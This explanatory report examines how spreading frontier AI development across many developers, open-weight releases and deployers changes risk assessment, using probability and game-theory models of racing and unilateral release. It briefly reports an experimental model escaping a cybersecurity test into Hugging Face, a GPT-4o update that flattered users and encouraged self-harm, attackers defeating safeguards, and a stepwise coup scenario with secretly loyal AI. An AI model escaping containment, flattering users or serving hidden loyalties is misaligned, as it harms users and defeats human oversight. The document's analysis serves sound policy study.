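# How distributing AI development across many organisations changes risk assessment and safety measures

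## Developers, open-weight releases and deployers: who does what

A few competing companies, mostly in the United States and China, build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Many more organisations then copy those models, change them and put them into products. As a result, the company that knows most about a model often doesn't run it, and nobody sees everything that people do with it. This makes it harder to judge how dangerous a model is, decide who is responsible for harm, and keep safety commitments when a rival has made none.

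### Basic terms

A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. A *frontier developer* is an organisation that trains models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. If a developer keeps the weights private, the model is a *closed model*, and outsiders can use it only through an interface the developer controls, such as a chat website or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests and receive answers. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is an *open-weight model*, which anyone can download, run and modify. People often call these models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the term is loose, because most developers hold back the training data and the training process. Concordia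 AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models.

Two techniques let one organisation build on another's model. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further on additional data. Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang (2024) say in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* that it can make a model safer or less safe. Some closed developers let customers fine-tune their models without giving them the weights. *Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. Any paying customer can collect these outputs, so a developer can lose some of its advantage even if it keeps its weights private. Hedlin (2026) proposes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that closed developers sell distillation rights to American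 makers of open-weight models.

*Risk assessment* means identifying how a model could cause harm, testing for the abilities that harm would require, and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Assessors may consider the *marginal risk* of a release, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with existing models and tools, or the *aggregate risk* from all developers, models and deployments together.

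A *safeguard* is a measure that stops or limits harmful use, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring use, or banning accounts. Developers layer several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), from an expert group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that sophisticated attackers got past safeguards around half the time when they had ten attempts.

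A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities trigger which protections. Tse and colleagues recommend a scheme with three zones. Under this scheme, a developer may publish the weights of a green-zone model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow-zone model, and should suspend the release of a red-zone model.

### One model's path from developer to user

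Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, trained the model Kimi K2.5 and published its weights. Cursor, an American company that sells an AI coding tool, trained the model further and launched the result in March 2026 as Composer 2. Fireworks AI supplied the servers, and programmers at many other firms now use the product. Cursor is a *downstream modifier*, an organisation that changes another developer's model and uses or releases the result. It is also a *downstream deployer*, an organisation that builds a product or service on a model someone else trained.

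Control passes from hand to hand along the way:

| Step | Who can test the model | Who can add a safeguard | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and internal use | Moonshot, and outsiders it lets in | Moonshot | Moonshot |
| Release of the weights | Anyone with enough hardware | Anyone, on their own copy | Nobody |
| Modification | Cursor | Cursor | Cursor, for its own version |
| Hosting | Fireworks AI and its customers | Fireworks AI, on its own servers | Fireworks AI, on its own servers |
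| Use in a product | Cursor; its customers, from outside | Cursor; its customers, by limiting what the tool can touch | Cursor; its customers, by dropping it |

Training is the developer's best chance to act, since nobody downstream can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. A model can also do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it, and at that stage the public depends entirely on the developer's own testing and containment. Hall recounts in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that in the summer of 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models.

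Releasing a model's weights limits what its developer can do about flaws found later. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop distributing such a model, but existing copies keep working. Open weights also let outsiders study a model far more closely than an API allows, so more people can find its flaws.

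A developer can reduce this problem by releasing a model in stages. According to the framework it co-wrote, Z.AI first let selected security partners evaluate GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could still change its plans at any point before it published the weights.

Modification can produce what is in effect a new model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two rounds of training. The first used a large dataset that was mostly code. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks and the training strengthens whatever scores well. Cursor had picked Kimi K2.5 as the base model for its running performance and its results on tests of how well it predicted Cursor's own code, knew about coding and kept track of a program's state,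 all of which measure ability or efficiency. During the second round, the model started leaving long stretches of its reasoning in code comments or using only the command line, and Cursor added rewards to correct this. These habits are fairly harmless, but no test of the original Kimi K2.5 could have caught them because they arose in Cursor's training.

Customers could not easily have checked the original model either, because Cursor's launch announcement did not name it. According to VentureBeat, an outside developer identified it within hours by routing Cursor's traffic through a server on his own machine and reading the model's name in a request. Moonshot then confirmed the connection and said that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI's platform under an authorised commercial partnership. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced Moonshot's statement.

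Hosts matter most for the largest models. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, and most organisations lack the computing power and skill to run or fine-tune a model of that size. A host can watch for abuse and cut off a customer, much as a closed developer can, though a customer with enough money can move to another host or rent the machines directly. Websites that only distribute weights have less control. They can remove a model from their listings, but people keep uploading modified versions, and Tse and colleagues note that the original developer's restrictions on use do not reliably carry over to these versions.

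The last organisation in the chain decides what the model can access and do. Composer 2 can edit files, run commands and search the web, and a mistake there does more harm than a bad answer in a chat window. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told Hall that "safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including the permissions an AI agent receives. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains how the European Union's AI Act reflects this division of labour, with separate duties for model providers, system providers and deployers.

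With a closed model, one company often fills most of these roles. Srikumar and colleagues think this may simplify accountability but reduce outside visibility and increase central control.

### What "concentrated" and "distributed" can mean

AI "takeoff" is the climb from roughly human-level systems to far stronger ones. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, suggested asking where takeoff will fall between concentrated (inside one organisation in one country) and distributed (across many organisations and countries), rather than whether it will be fast or slow. *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the word covers three separate things: who develops the models, who provides them as a service, and who directs what they do. AI can be concentrated in one of these senses and distributed in another. For example,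 a few developers could license their models to hundreds of independent hosts, or a few hosts could serve millions of users who each decide what the AI works on.

Questions about safety need a slightly finer division, into five senses:

- The number of frontier developers determines how many companies have to accept a safety rule.
- The number of countries determines how many governments have to enforce it.
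- The spread of access determines how many people could misuse a model.
- Ownership of compute, the specialised chips that run AI, determines who could cut a developer off.
- Control over decisions determines whose purposes the systems serve.

Compute can be fairly spread out across companies but concentrated in one country. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half. Hedlin cites an estimate that the United States hosts 75% of the world's computing capacity. The companies that use chips also don't always own them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that some frontier developers mostly rent theirs from other companies.

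The forum post applies its distinction to a common fear, that all powerful AIs will in effect act as a single agent with aims hostile to humans. The post argues that this presupposes concentrated *control*, and is much less likely if millions of users point their AIs at different goals, even when only a few companies build them. This seems right for deliberate instructions. It is less reassuring if most of those users run versions of the same few models, because they inherit whatever the original training put into the model, whichever tasks they choose. Tse and colleagues warn that unresolved flaws in a widely used base model spread to the applications built on it and can make them fail together.

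### The landscape in December 2026

American companies lead, mainly with closed models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five of the top frontier developers, all American or American-owned: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese. Hedlin lists four, each from a different company: GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. They trail the best closed models by months. Including their makers gives nine frontier developers, and a looser definition would add a few more. Countries other than the United States and China produce little at this level. By one count that Hedlin cites, the United States produced 59 significant models in 2025, China 35, and France and the United Kingdom one each.

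Most Chinese labs publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 of the main open models and found that Chinese ones overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then widened the gap. In August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, were Chinese and open-weight. That figure leaves out everyone who goes directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is better evidence of what developers choose when they shop around than of AI use as a whole.

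Modified versions number in the hundreds of thousands. Constellation Research reported that in August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family and 82,506 from Google's, with roughly 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appearing every day. Alibaba's own figure for Qwen is more than 300,000 (Fortune, 2026). The Hugging Face figure is safer to use because Hugging Face is counting models on its own site, but it is still a rough guide. It includes some derivatives that are just compressed copies of the original, and it leaves out models that a company modifies privately and sells as a product, such as Composer 2.

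Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* shows that these fine-tuned derivatives are increasingly concentrated in five model families: Qwen, Meta's Llama, Mistral, Google's and DeepSeek's. This happened even though many more organisations released open models in 2025 than before.

Deployers are harder to count, because a company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to tell anyone. Hugging Face (2026) reports that it had 13 million users and more than 2 million public models in 2025, though many of those users are hobbyists and students. Epoch AI projects that the number of very large models, those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, will grow from only a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, though existing frontier developers could build all of them.

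People who accept this picture still disagree about what to aim for. Some want one or a few frontier developers; others want many, with capable models widely available; a third group wants several developers under shared rules. They disagree on five questions: how much one developer's risk depends on what others have released; which safety measures still work after an open-weight release, and how long a closed model's lead lasts; who is responsible for harm when many organisations handle one model; whether developers will keep safety commitments that rivals can ignore; and whether merging projects would reduce racing and improve security.

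## The case for few developers

People who want few frontier developers argue that each additional developer makes a catastrophe more likely. More developers mean more chances to build a dangerous model, more chances that somebody takes a risk the others would refuse, and more pressure to cut corners on safety. These arguments rest on different assumptions, so one can be wrong even if the others are right.

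### Independent chances

Suppose each developer has a probability p of causing a catastrophe, and one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. One developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p. All n of them avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1%, the total risk is 1% with one developer, 4.9% with five and 18.2% with twenty. While p is small, the total is close to n × p, so doubling the number of developers nearly doubles the risk.

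Developers differ in how careful they are, and the least careful one can account for most of the total risk. If nineteen developers each carry a 0.1% risk and one carries a 10% risk, the total is 1 − (0.999^19 × 0.9), or 11.7%. The nineteen careful developers alone would account for only 1.9%. Closing ten of them would lower the total only to 10.8%, so cutting the number of developers reduces risk mainly if it removes the careless ones.

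Nobody has measured p, but the 1% used above is roughly in line with the estimates of worried experts. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reports that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI advances at around 10%. If that risk for the whole field is spread evenly over nine independent frontier developers, it comes to about 1.2% each.

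The assumption that developers fail independently is harder to defend. Frontier developers use similar training methods and similar kinds of data, so a hidden flaw in one company's approach may well be in everyone's. If the developers all fail or all succeed together, the total risk from twenty of them is 1%, the same as from one. If half of each developer's 1% risk comes from a shared flaw and half from its own mistakes, the total risk from twenty developers is about 10%, compared with 18% if their failures were independent.

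Uncertainty about how hard it is to make AI safe has a similar effect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that present methods are safe, and a 10% chance that they leave each developer with an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each developer's risk is still 1%, but the combined risk from twenty developers is now 8.8%, and it can never exceed 10% however many join.

The other reply is that p can change with the number of developers. Twenty developers at 0.05% carry about the same total risk as one at 1%, so a field of twenty would be no riskier than a single developer if each became twenty times safer. Developers could become safer by adopting each other's safety research or competing on safety, though a twentyfold improvement would be hard to achieve. Adding developers can also raise p, as discussed in the racing argument below.

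Counting companies is also a little misleading, because a single developer that trains twenty models, each with a 1% risk, runs the same overall risk of 18.2% as twenty developers that train one each. The advantage of a single developer is that one management team can cancel the fourth model if the third shows alarming behaviour, whereas with twenty developers somebody has to persuade or compel all the others to stop.

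### Is one failure enough?

The formula counts any single failure as a catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the best-known argument that one failure could be enough. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

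Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

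Two of his scenarios apply to AI in different ways. In "easy nukes", mass destruction becomes so easy that small groups can cause it. Asya Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, describes an AI version in which very many people can build unsafe artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at all intellectual work) before anyone can build safe AGI. Bergal's reason is that small teams tend to reproduce large organisations' results soon afterwards, with far fewer resources.

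In a "safe first strike" scenario, only a few powerful actors can cause devastation, but they have strong incentives to do it. Bostrom puts a race to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in this category. A leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and losing its lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

Having fewer frontier developers would ease such a race. It would help much less in Bergal's scenario, where the danger comes from the many organisations that catch up later. Reducing both risks would require limiting who can obtain or copy the most capable models, as well as how many companies train them.

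The case against applying Bostrom's view to AI projects is that other AI systems could contain a bad one. They might detect its intrusions, patch the software it attacks or help people shut it down. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if at least two developers fail, because the other systems can contain a single bad model. If each developer has a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, five developers carry a risk of about 0.1%. A lone developer carries a risk of 1%, since nobody else has a comparable system to contain its model. Going from one developer to five would therefore cut the risk tenfold, although with twenty developers it rises to 1.7%.

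The case for few developers therefore depends largely on whether attack is easier than defence, and its supporters generally think it is. A pathogen spreads faster than a vaccine, and a safe AI that arrives three months before an unsafe one may not have enough time to prepare defences. An attacker's advantage is plausible for engineered pandemics but less so for cyberattacks, where defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws first. The effect of flaws shared between developers' models also depends on this balance. Shared flaws make adding developers less dangerous if one failure is enough to cause a disaster, but more dangerous if safety depends on some models staying sound when others fail.

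### The unilateralist's curse

A developer can also do harm through a deliberate choice that it believes is good. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a situation in which any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everybody. Each actor estimates the value of the step, and some overestimate it. Since any actor can take the step alone, whether it happens depends on the actor with the most optimistic estimate.

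One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became a major pest. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model would be similar, because any developer with a comparable model can do it alone and nobody can undo it.

Suppose the true value of a release is −1, where anything below zero does more harm than good, and none of the actors deciding whether to go ahead is selfish or biased towards release. Each actor perceives the true value plus a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error greater than 1 and happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about 50% with four actors, 58% with five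 (1 − 0.84^5) and 97% with twenty.

Better evidence makes each actor much less likely to go ahead by mistake. If shared test results halved the standard deviation of the errors, each actor would do so only 2.3% of the time, and at least one of five would do so 11% of the time.

Actors can also correct for the curse without talking to each other. In an auction, a sensible bidder knows that the winner has probably overestimated the prize, and bids lower to allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues work out the equivalent for this case, assuming that the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If there are two actors, each should go ahead only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54. If there are four, the threshold rises to 1, which reduces the chance that at least one of them makes the harmful release from 50% to 9%. If the release were actually good, with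 a true value of +1, at least one of the four would still go ahead 94% of the time, so the extra caution would rarely block it.

A majority vote works even better. In the example with five actors, at least three would have to make the same mistake, which happens about 3% of the time. A single developer deciding alone would make the harmful release 16% of the time. This weakens the curse as an argument for having few developers, because collective decisions are safer than either leaving the choice to one developer or letting each developer act independently.

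The vote works only if those who lose it comply. Bostrom and colleagues cite an encouraging precedent from 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines. Frontier developers, however, have far more money at stake than those scientists did.

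Developers who read the same research and run the same tests make similar errors, which brings the result for five actors closer to the 16% for one. Self-selection among frontier developers has the opposite effect. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who think an initiative is a bad idea may never become able to carry it out, so a vote among those who can is skewed towards optimists. This probably applies to AI, since someone who thinks frontier models are too dangerous to build has less reason to start a company that builds them. In that case even one developer's estimate is likely to be too favourable, and having fewer developers doesn't correct the bias.

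Another objection is historical: dissidents and mavericks have often done good by ignoring their peers. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was, although most people with access presumably thought he shouldn't. A forum reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, complains that people tend to invoke the curse when they want to stop others from acting. Bostrom and colleagues respond that successful defiance may simply be more memorable than the failures. They add that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independence. This is a reasonable answer for irreversible steps. It is much less clear that too many people act unilaterally when others can undo the step, as when someone publishes a critical safety finding that later proves mistaken.

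### Racing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the number of developers affects how carefully each one behaves. In the model, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

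A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The maximum skill level, μ, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness, since giving up all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score.

The simplest case is the one in which no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, which its own carelessness causes only if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when gain and cost are equal, which gives

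s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if μ is at least en. An extra rival makes cutting corners no more rewarding here. What changes is that each team becomes less likely to win, and so gives less weight to the disaster it would cause if it did. Enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving the enmity reduces the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams.

If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses a safety level of s = x/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. Less capable teams therefore take more risk. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again up to 1.

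Putting numbers into the formulas, with enmity at 0.5, gives these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Skill matters little (μ = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters a lot (μ = 4): two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams usually increases the risk. It can reduce the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only low-capability teams cut corners, and the winner is less likely to be one of them when more teams compete. At this level of enmity, extra teams start to help once μ, which measures how much skill matters, passes about 3.8. The risk has already dropped to around 5% by then, so there is little left for them to reduce.

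Armstrong and colleagues also find, surprisingly, that the race is always safest when nobody knows anybody's capability. Frontier developers today publish test scores for their released models but keep stronger models private, which puts them somewhere between the last two rows of the table. This finding doesn't mean they should hide more, because teams in the model can use information only to race, whereas real developers can also use it to negotiate and to check that others keep their promises. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

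Other simplifications in the model matter more: precautions always slow a team down, there is one race with one winner, and no regulator or customer punishes recklessness. In practice, some safety work makes a product better, since companies don't want to buy an agent that deletes their files. The model is best used to understand which conditions make a race dangerous. It doesn't estimate the actual risk, and it suggests that hostility between developers matters as much as their number.

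### When the catastrophe cancels out

Tan (2025) argues that even a very large danger would not frighten everyone into slowing down. The paper, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (December 2025, revised May 2026), considers two players, such as the United States and China, who are deciding whether to deploy AGI first.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the probability that it is safe, D the loss each player suffers in a catastrophe and I the cost of deploying. In the winner-takes-all version, the player who deploys first expects πV − (1 − π)D − I. The other player expects −(1 − π)D, since it gets none of V but suffers the same loss in a catastrophe. The catastrophe term is the same in both expressions, so it cancels when a player compares deploying first with following, and deploying first is better whenever V is greater than I/π.

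For example, if π is 0.8 and I is 1, each player prefers to lead once V exceeds 1.25, whatever the size of D. But if D is 100, deployment is worth more than nobody deploying only when V exceeds 26.25. Between these values, both players rush to deploy even though each expects to lose by it. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the region's upper limit rises to 251.25 while its lower limit stays at 1.25, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the region without deterring either player.

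The result depends heavily on the assumption that a player who waits will certainly see its rival deploy. If there is even a 10% chance that the rival would also hold back, waiting avoids the catastrophe a tenth of the time, so D, the size of the catastrophe, no longer cancels out. A player should then deploy only if V exceeds 3.75 when D is 100, and only if V exceeds 26.25 when D is 1,000.

Tan acknowledges that the model treats the rival's acceleration as given, and contrasts it with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players choose before the race begins whether to cooperate. In that model, mutual restraint is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first. The two results are compatible because the same danger can hold players back while each thinks the other might stop, but have no effect once each is sure the other won't.

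Tan's argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the winner takes all. If the two players would share the prize equally, neither gains by going first, and the suicide region disappears. Several frontier developers share the market today, which suggests that being second is not yet ruinous, though Tan's argument concerns a future system powerful enough to dominate its rivals.

The outcome can be worse if we drop the assumption that both developers are equally safe. If each believes its own system is safer than its rival's, each sees deploying first as a way to protect the world, and a larger D strengthens that motive. The same algebra implies that a developer who thinks its rival is more careful should let the rival go first, though it is hard to think of a developer that has said so.

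The cancellation already occurs with two players, and Tan expects it to persist with more. The model therefore supports having one developer, or binding rules on all developers, but gives no reason to prefer five developers to twenty. Tan proposes remedies that would keep several developers but change their incentives, such as making whoever deploys an uncertified system forfeit a large deposit, or sharing the winner's profits with the losers.

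### What proponents want to do about it

The most direct conclusion is that there should be fewer projects. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, which removes a rival and can also reduce enmity. Real mergers may or may not have that effect.

Governments could instead limit who may train frontier models, through licences that require adequate testing and security. In the example of nineteen careful developers and one careless one, licensing can exclude the careless one without stopping the others. Bostrom makes a similar suggestion for biology, where a few closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Closed AI models are already offered in much the same way. Bostrom also warns that the global institutions needed to enforce such limits could become a single point of failure if a harmful ideology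 or interest group captured them.

Scher and colleagues go furthest, arguing that nobody should build superintelligence yet. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long advocated stopping its development. They think AI developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, so they propose an international halt that could last for decades.

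Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low enough to prohibit training another model on the scale of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which took about 5 × 10^24 operations, though people could keep using existing AI. The agreement would also restrict research on better algorithms, because better algorithms let developers build a stronger model with the same amount of computing.

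To check compliance, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and monitor what their owners do with them. This is feasible because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. For research, which leaves less of a trace, the proposal includes interviews and protection for whistleblowers.

The authors insist that a halt must be worldwide because a partial one would only change which developer leads. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up.

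Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the halt would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. It also faces the unilateralist's curse in reverse. Bostrom and colleagues note that when an agreement needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic party can block it, as the permanent members of the UN Security Council do with their vetoes. The draft reduces this problem by giving decisions to a small council and using sanctions against countries that stay out, but either of the two founding powers could still end the halt by leaving.

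Monitoring might make developers less likely to leave a halt. If each side can see that the other has stopped, neither has to assume that its rival will deploy anyway, and the size of the potential catastrophe is again a reason to wait. Tan warns that late in a race, monitoring could show a laggard that its rival is about to deploy and provoke it into rushing out an unsafe system first. That is a reason to start a halt early, while no developer is close to a system worth rushing out.

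## The case for many developers

People who want many developers worry more about one company succeeding and nobody else being able to resist it than about accidents and recklessness, the main concerns of those who want few. They also think that depending on a few models exposes everyone to the same mistakes, that outsiders catch flaws insiders miss, and that society is better at defending itself against a technology than a few companies are at keeping it to themselves.

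### Power

Anyone who wants to seize control of a country has traditionally needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and either group can refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by doing those people's jobs. They are most worried about AI systems that obey a single leader, systems trained to have secret loyalties, and a small group having exclusive access to the strongest systems.

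A company's leaders could get there in steps:

1. The company automates its own AI research, and its lead starts to grow.
2. It keeps its best model for internal use, and only a few executives can use it freely. AI now does the work of many employees who might have objected or talked to the press.
3. The executives train the model to put their wishes above the law. Since the model helps to build its successors, they can inherit the loyalty.
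4. The government and the army adopt the company's systems because nobody else sells anything as good.
5. The executives give the order, and the people who would once have had to carry it out no longer matter.

A head of state could follow much the same path with a government project.

Rivals can interrupt most of these steps. A ministry with two suppliers can use one company's models to look for hidden loyalties in the other's. Uneasy employees can leave for a competitor. If somebody attempts a coup, the people resisting it have comparable AI.

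Even a sole leading developer with good intentions would be a problem, because everyone else would depend on those intentions lasting. It would also face less of the pressure from customers and competitors that normally restrains organisations. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, adds that people want incompatible things, so no single system could be good for everybody. He imagines one person with a superintelligent lawyer winning cases that deserve to fail. If everyone had such a lawyer, he thinks, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Zuckerberg (2026) set out this position in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal in July, and Meta published a longer version, *The Future is for Everyone*, in August.

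Some people in this camp would not be satisfied with having several frontier developers. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early statement of the case in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), which objected to proposals to license frontier models. He argued that people with a model's weights can adapt it to any purpose, while everyone else gets only what the company's interface allows. If AI became powerful enough, that gap could make a few companies stronger than states. It would also give outsiders a strong reason to steal the weights, bribe an employee or train their own model.

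Howard thought licensing would fail partly because training a frontier model cost about $100 million, which thousands of companies could afford. Three years later, Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, put the full cost in the billions. The higher cost supports Howard's fear of concentrated power but weakens his claim that limits on development are futile, because far fewer organisations could now avoid those limits by training their own models.

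The main weakness of the power argument is that having more developers also puts more people in a position to attempt a takeover. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance of trying, and a sole developer would always succeed. With five developers, the chance that at least one tries is 23%. To bring the overall risk down to 5%, the others would have to defeat about four attempts in five. That seems achievable if they are nearly as capable as the developer making the attempt, but much less so if they are far behind.

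In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg himself says that an AI system working on its own efficiency could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power, and so outweigh everyone else combined. If we measure a developer's strength crudely, as its compute multiplied by its efficiency, a 100-fold efficiency advantage would let a developer with 1% of the world's AI compute outweigh the rest. A developer with 10%, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025, would need an advantage of just over ninefold.

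Zuckerberg hopes that several companies will reach AI self-improvement at about the same time, and he wants them to reserve most of their compute for people's own goals. But nobody controls the timing, and companies that reserve their compute this way would be holding back while a rival might not. He says competitors now copy innovations within months. That is probably fast enough for rivals to check one another while progress is gradual, but it could be too slow once AI systems are improving themselves.

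Evenly matched rivals might still fight or collude. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, a column whose author has a fiancé at Anthropic, compares Zuckerberg's plan to the TV series *House of the Dragon*. In the series, one family's near-monopoly on dragons keeps a brutal peace until the family splits into two sides that both have dragons, and civil war follows. Fiction isn't evidence, but a balance of power can indeed be violent. The column also points out that Zuckerberg's proposals suit Meta commercially. For example, legal protection for distillation would let Meta learn from stronger companies' models.

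Another way to limit a leader's power is to divide authority within the company. Zuckerberg says that no one, including him, should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta is giving its independent directors the power to approve its safety criteria and review each release against them. This does constrain him, but he still controls the company, so it's hard to know how well the arrangement would hold in a serious dispute.

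### Shared mistakes

Researchers call many organisations' reliance on the same model *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with farms that plant a single crop and can lose everything to one disease.

Suppose five organisations each use a model that fails on 5% of the problems it meets. They could all use the same model, or they could use five models whose failures have nothing to do with each other:

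| On a given problem | One shared model | Five independent models |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of organisations that fail | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance that at least one fails | 5% | 22.6% |
| Chance that at least three fail | 5% | 0.12% |
| Chance that all five fail | 5% | 0.00003% |

The average is the same for independent models and a shared model, but independent models have smaller, more frequent failures, while the shared model's failures are rarer and affect everybody. As with the number of developers, which is better depends on whether a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

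Monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, consider two firms that are each hiring one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either firm's own ranking but gives both firms the same list. The firms then choose in a random order, and each takes the best remaining candidate on its list.

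If two firms hire from the same pool using the same algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the algorithm's next choice. If they rank candidates separately, the second firm may spot a good candidate the first overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly general conditions, there is a level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it whatever the other does, yet both would hire better people on average if neither used it. So organisations that each sensibly pick the best available AI model can end up worse off as a group.

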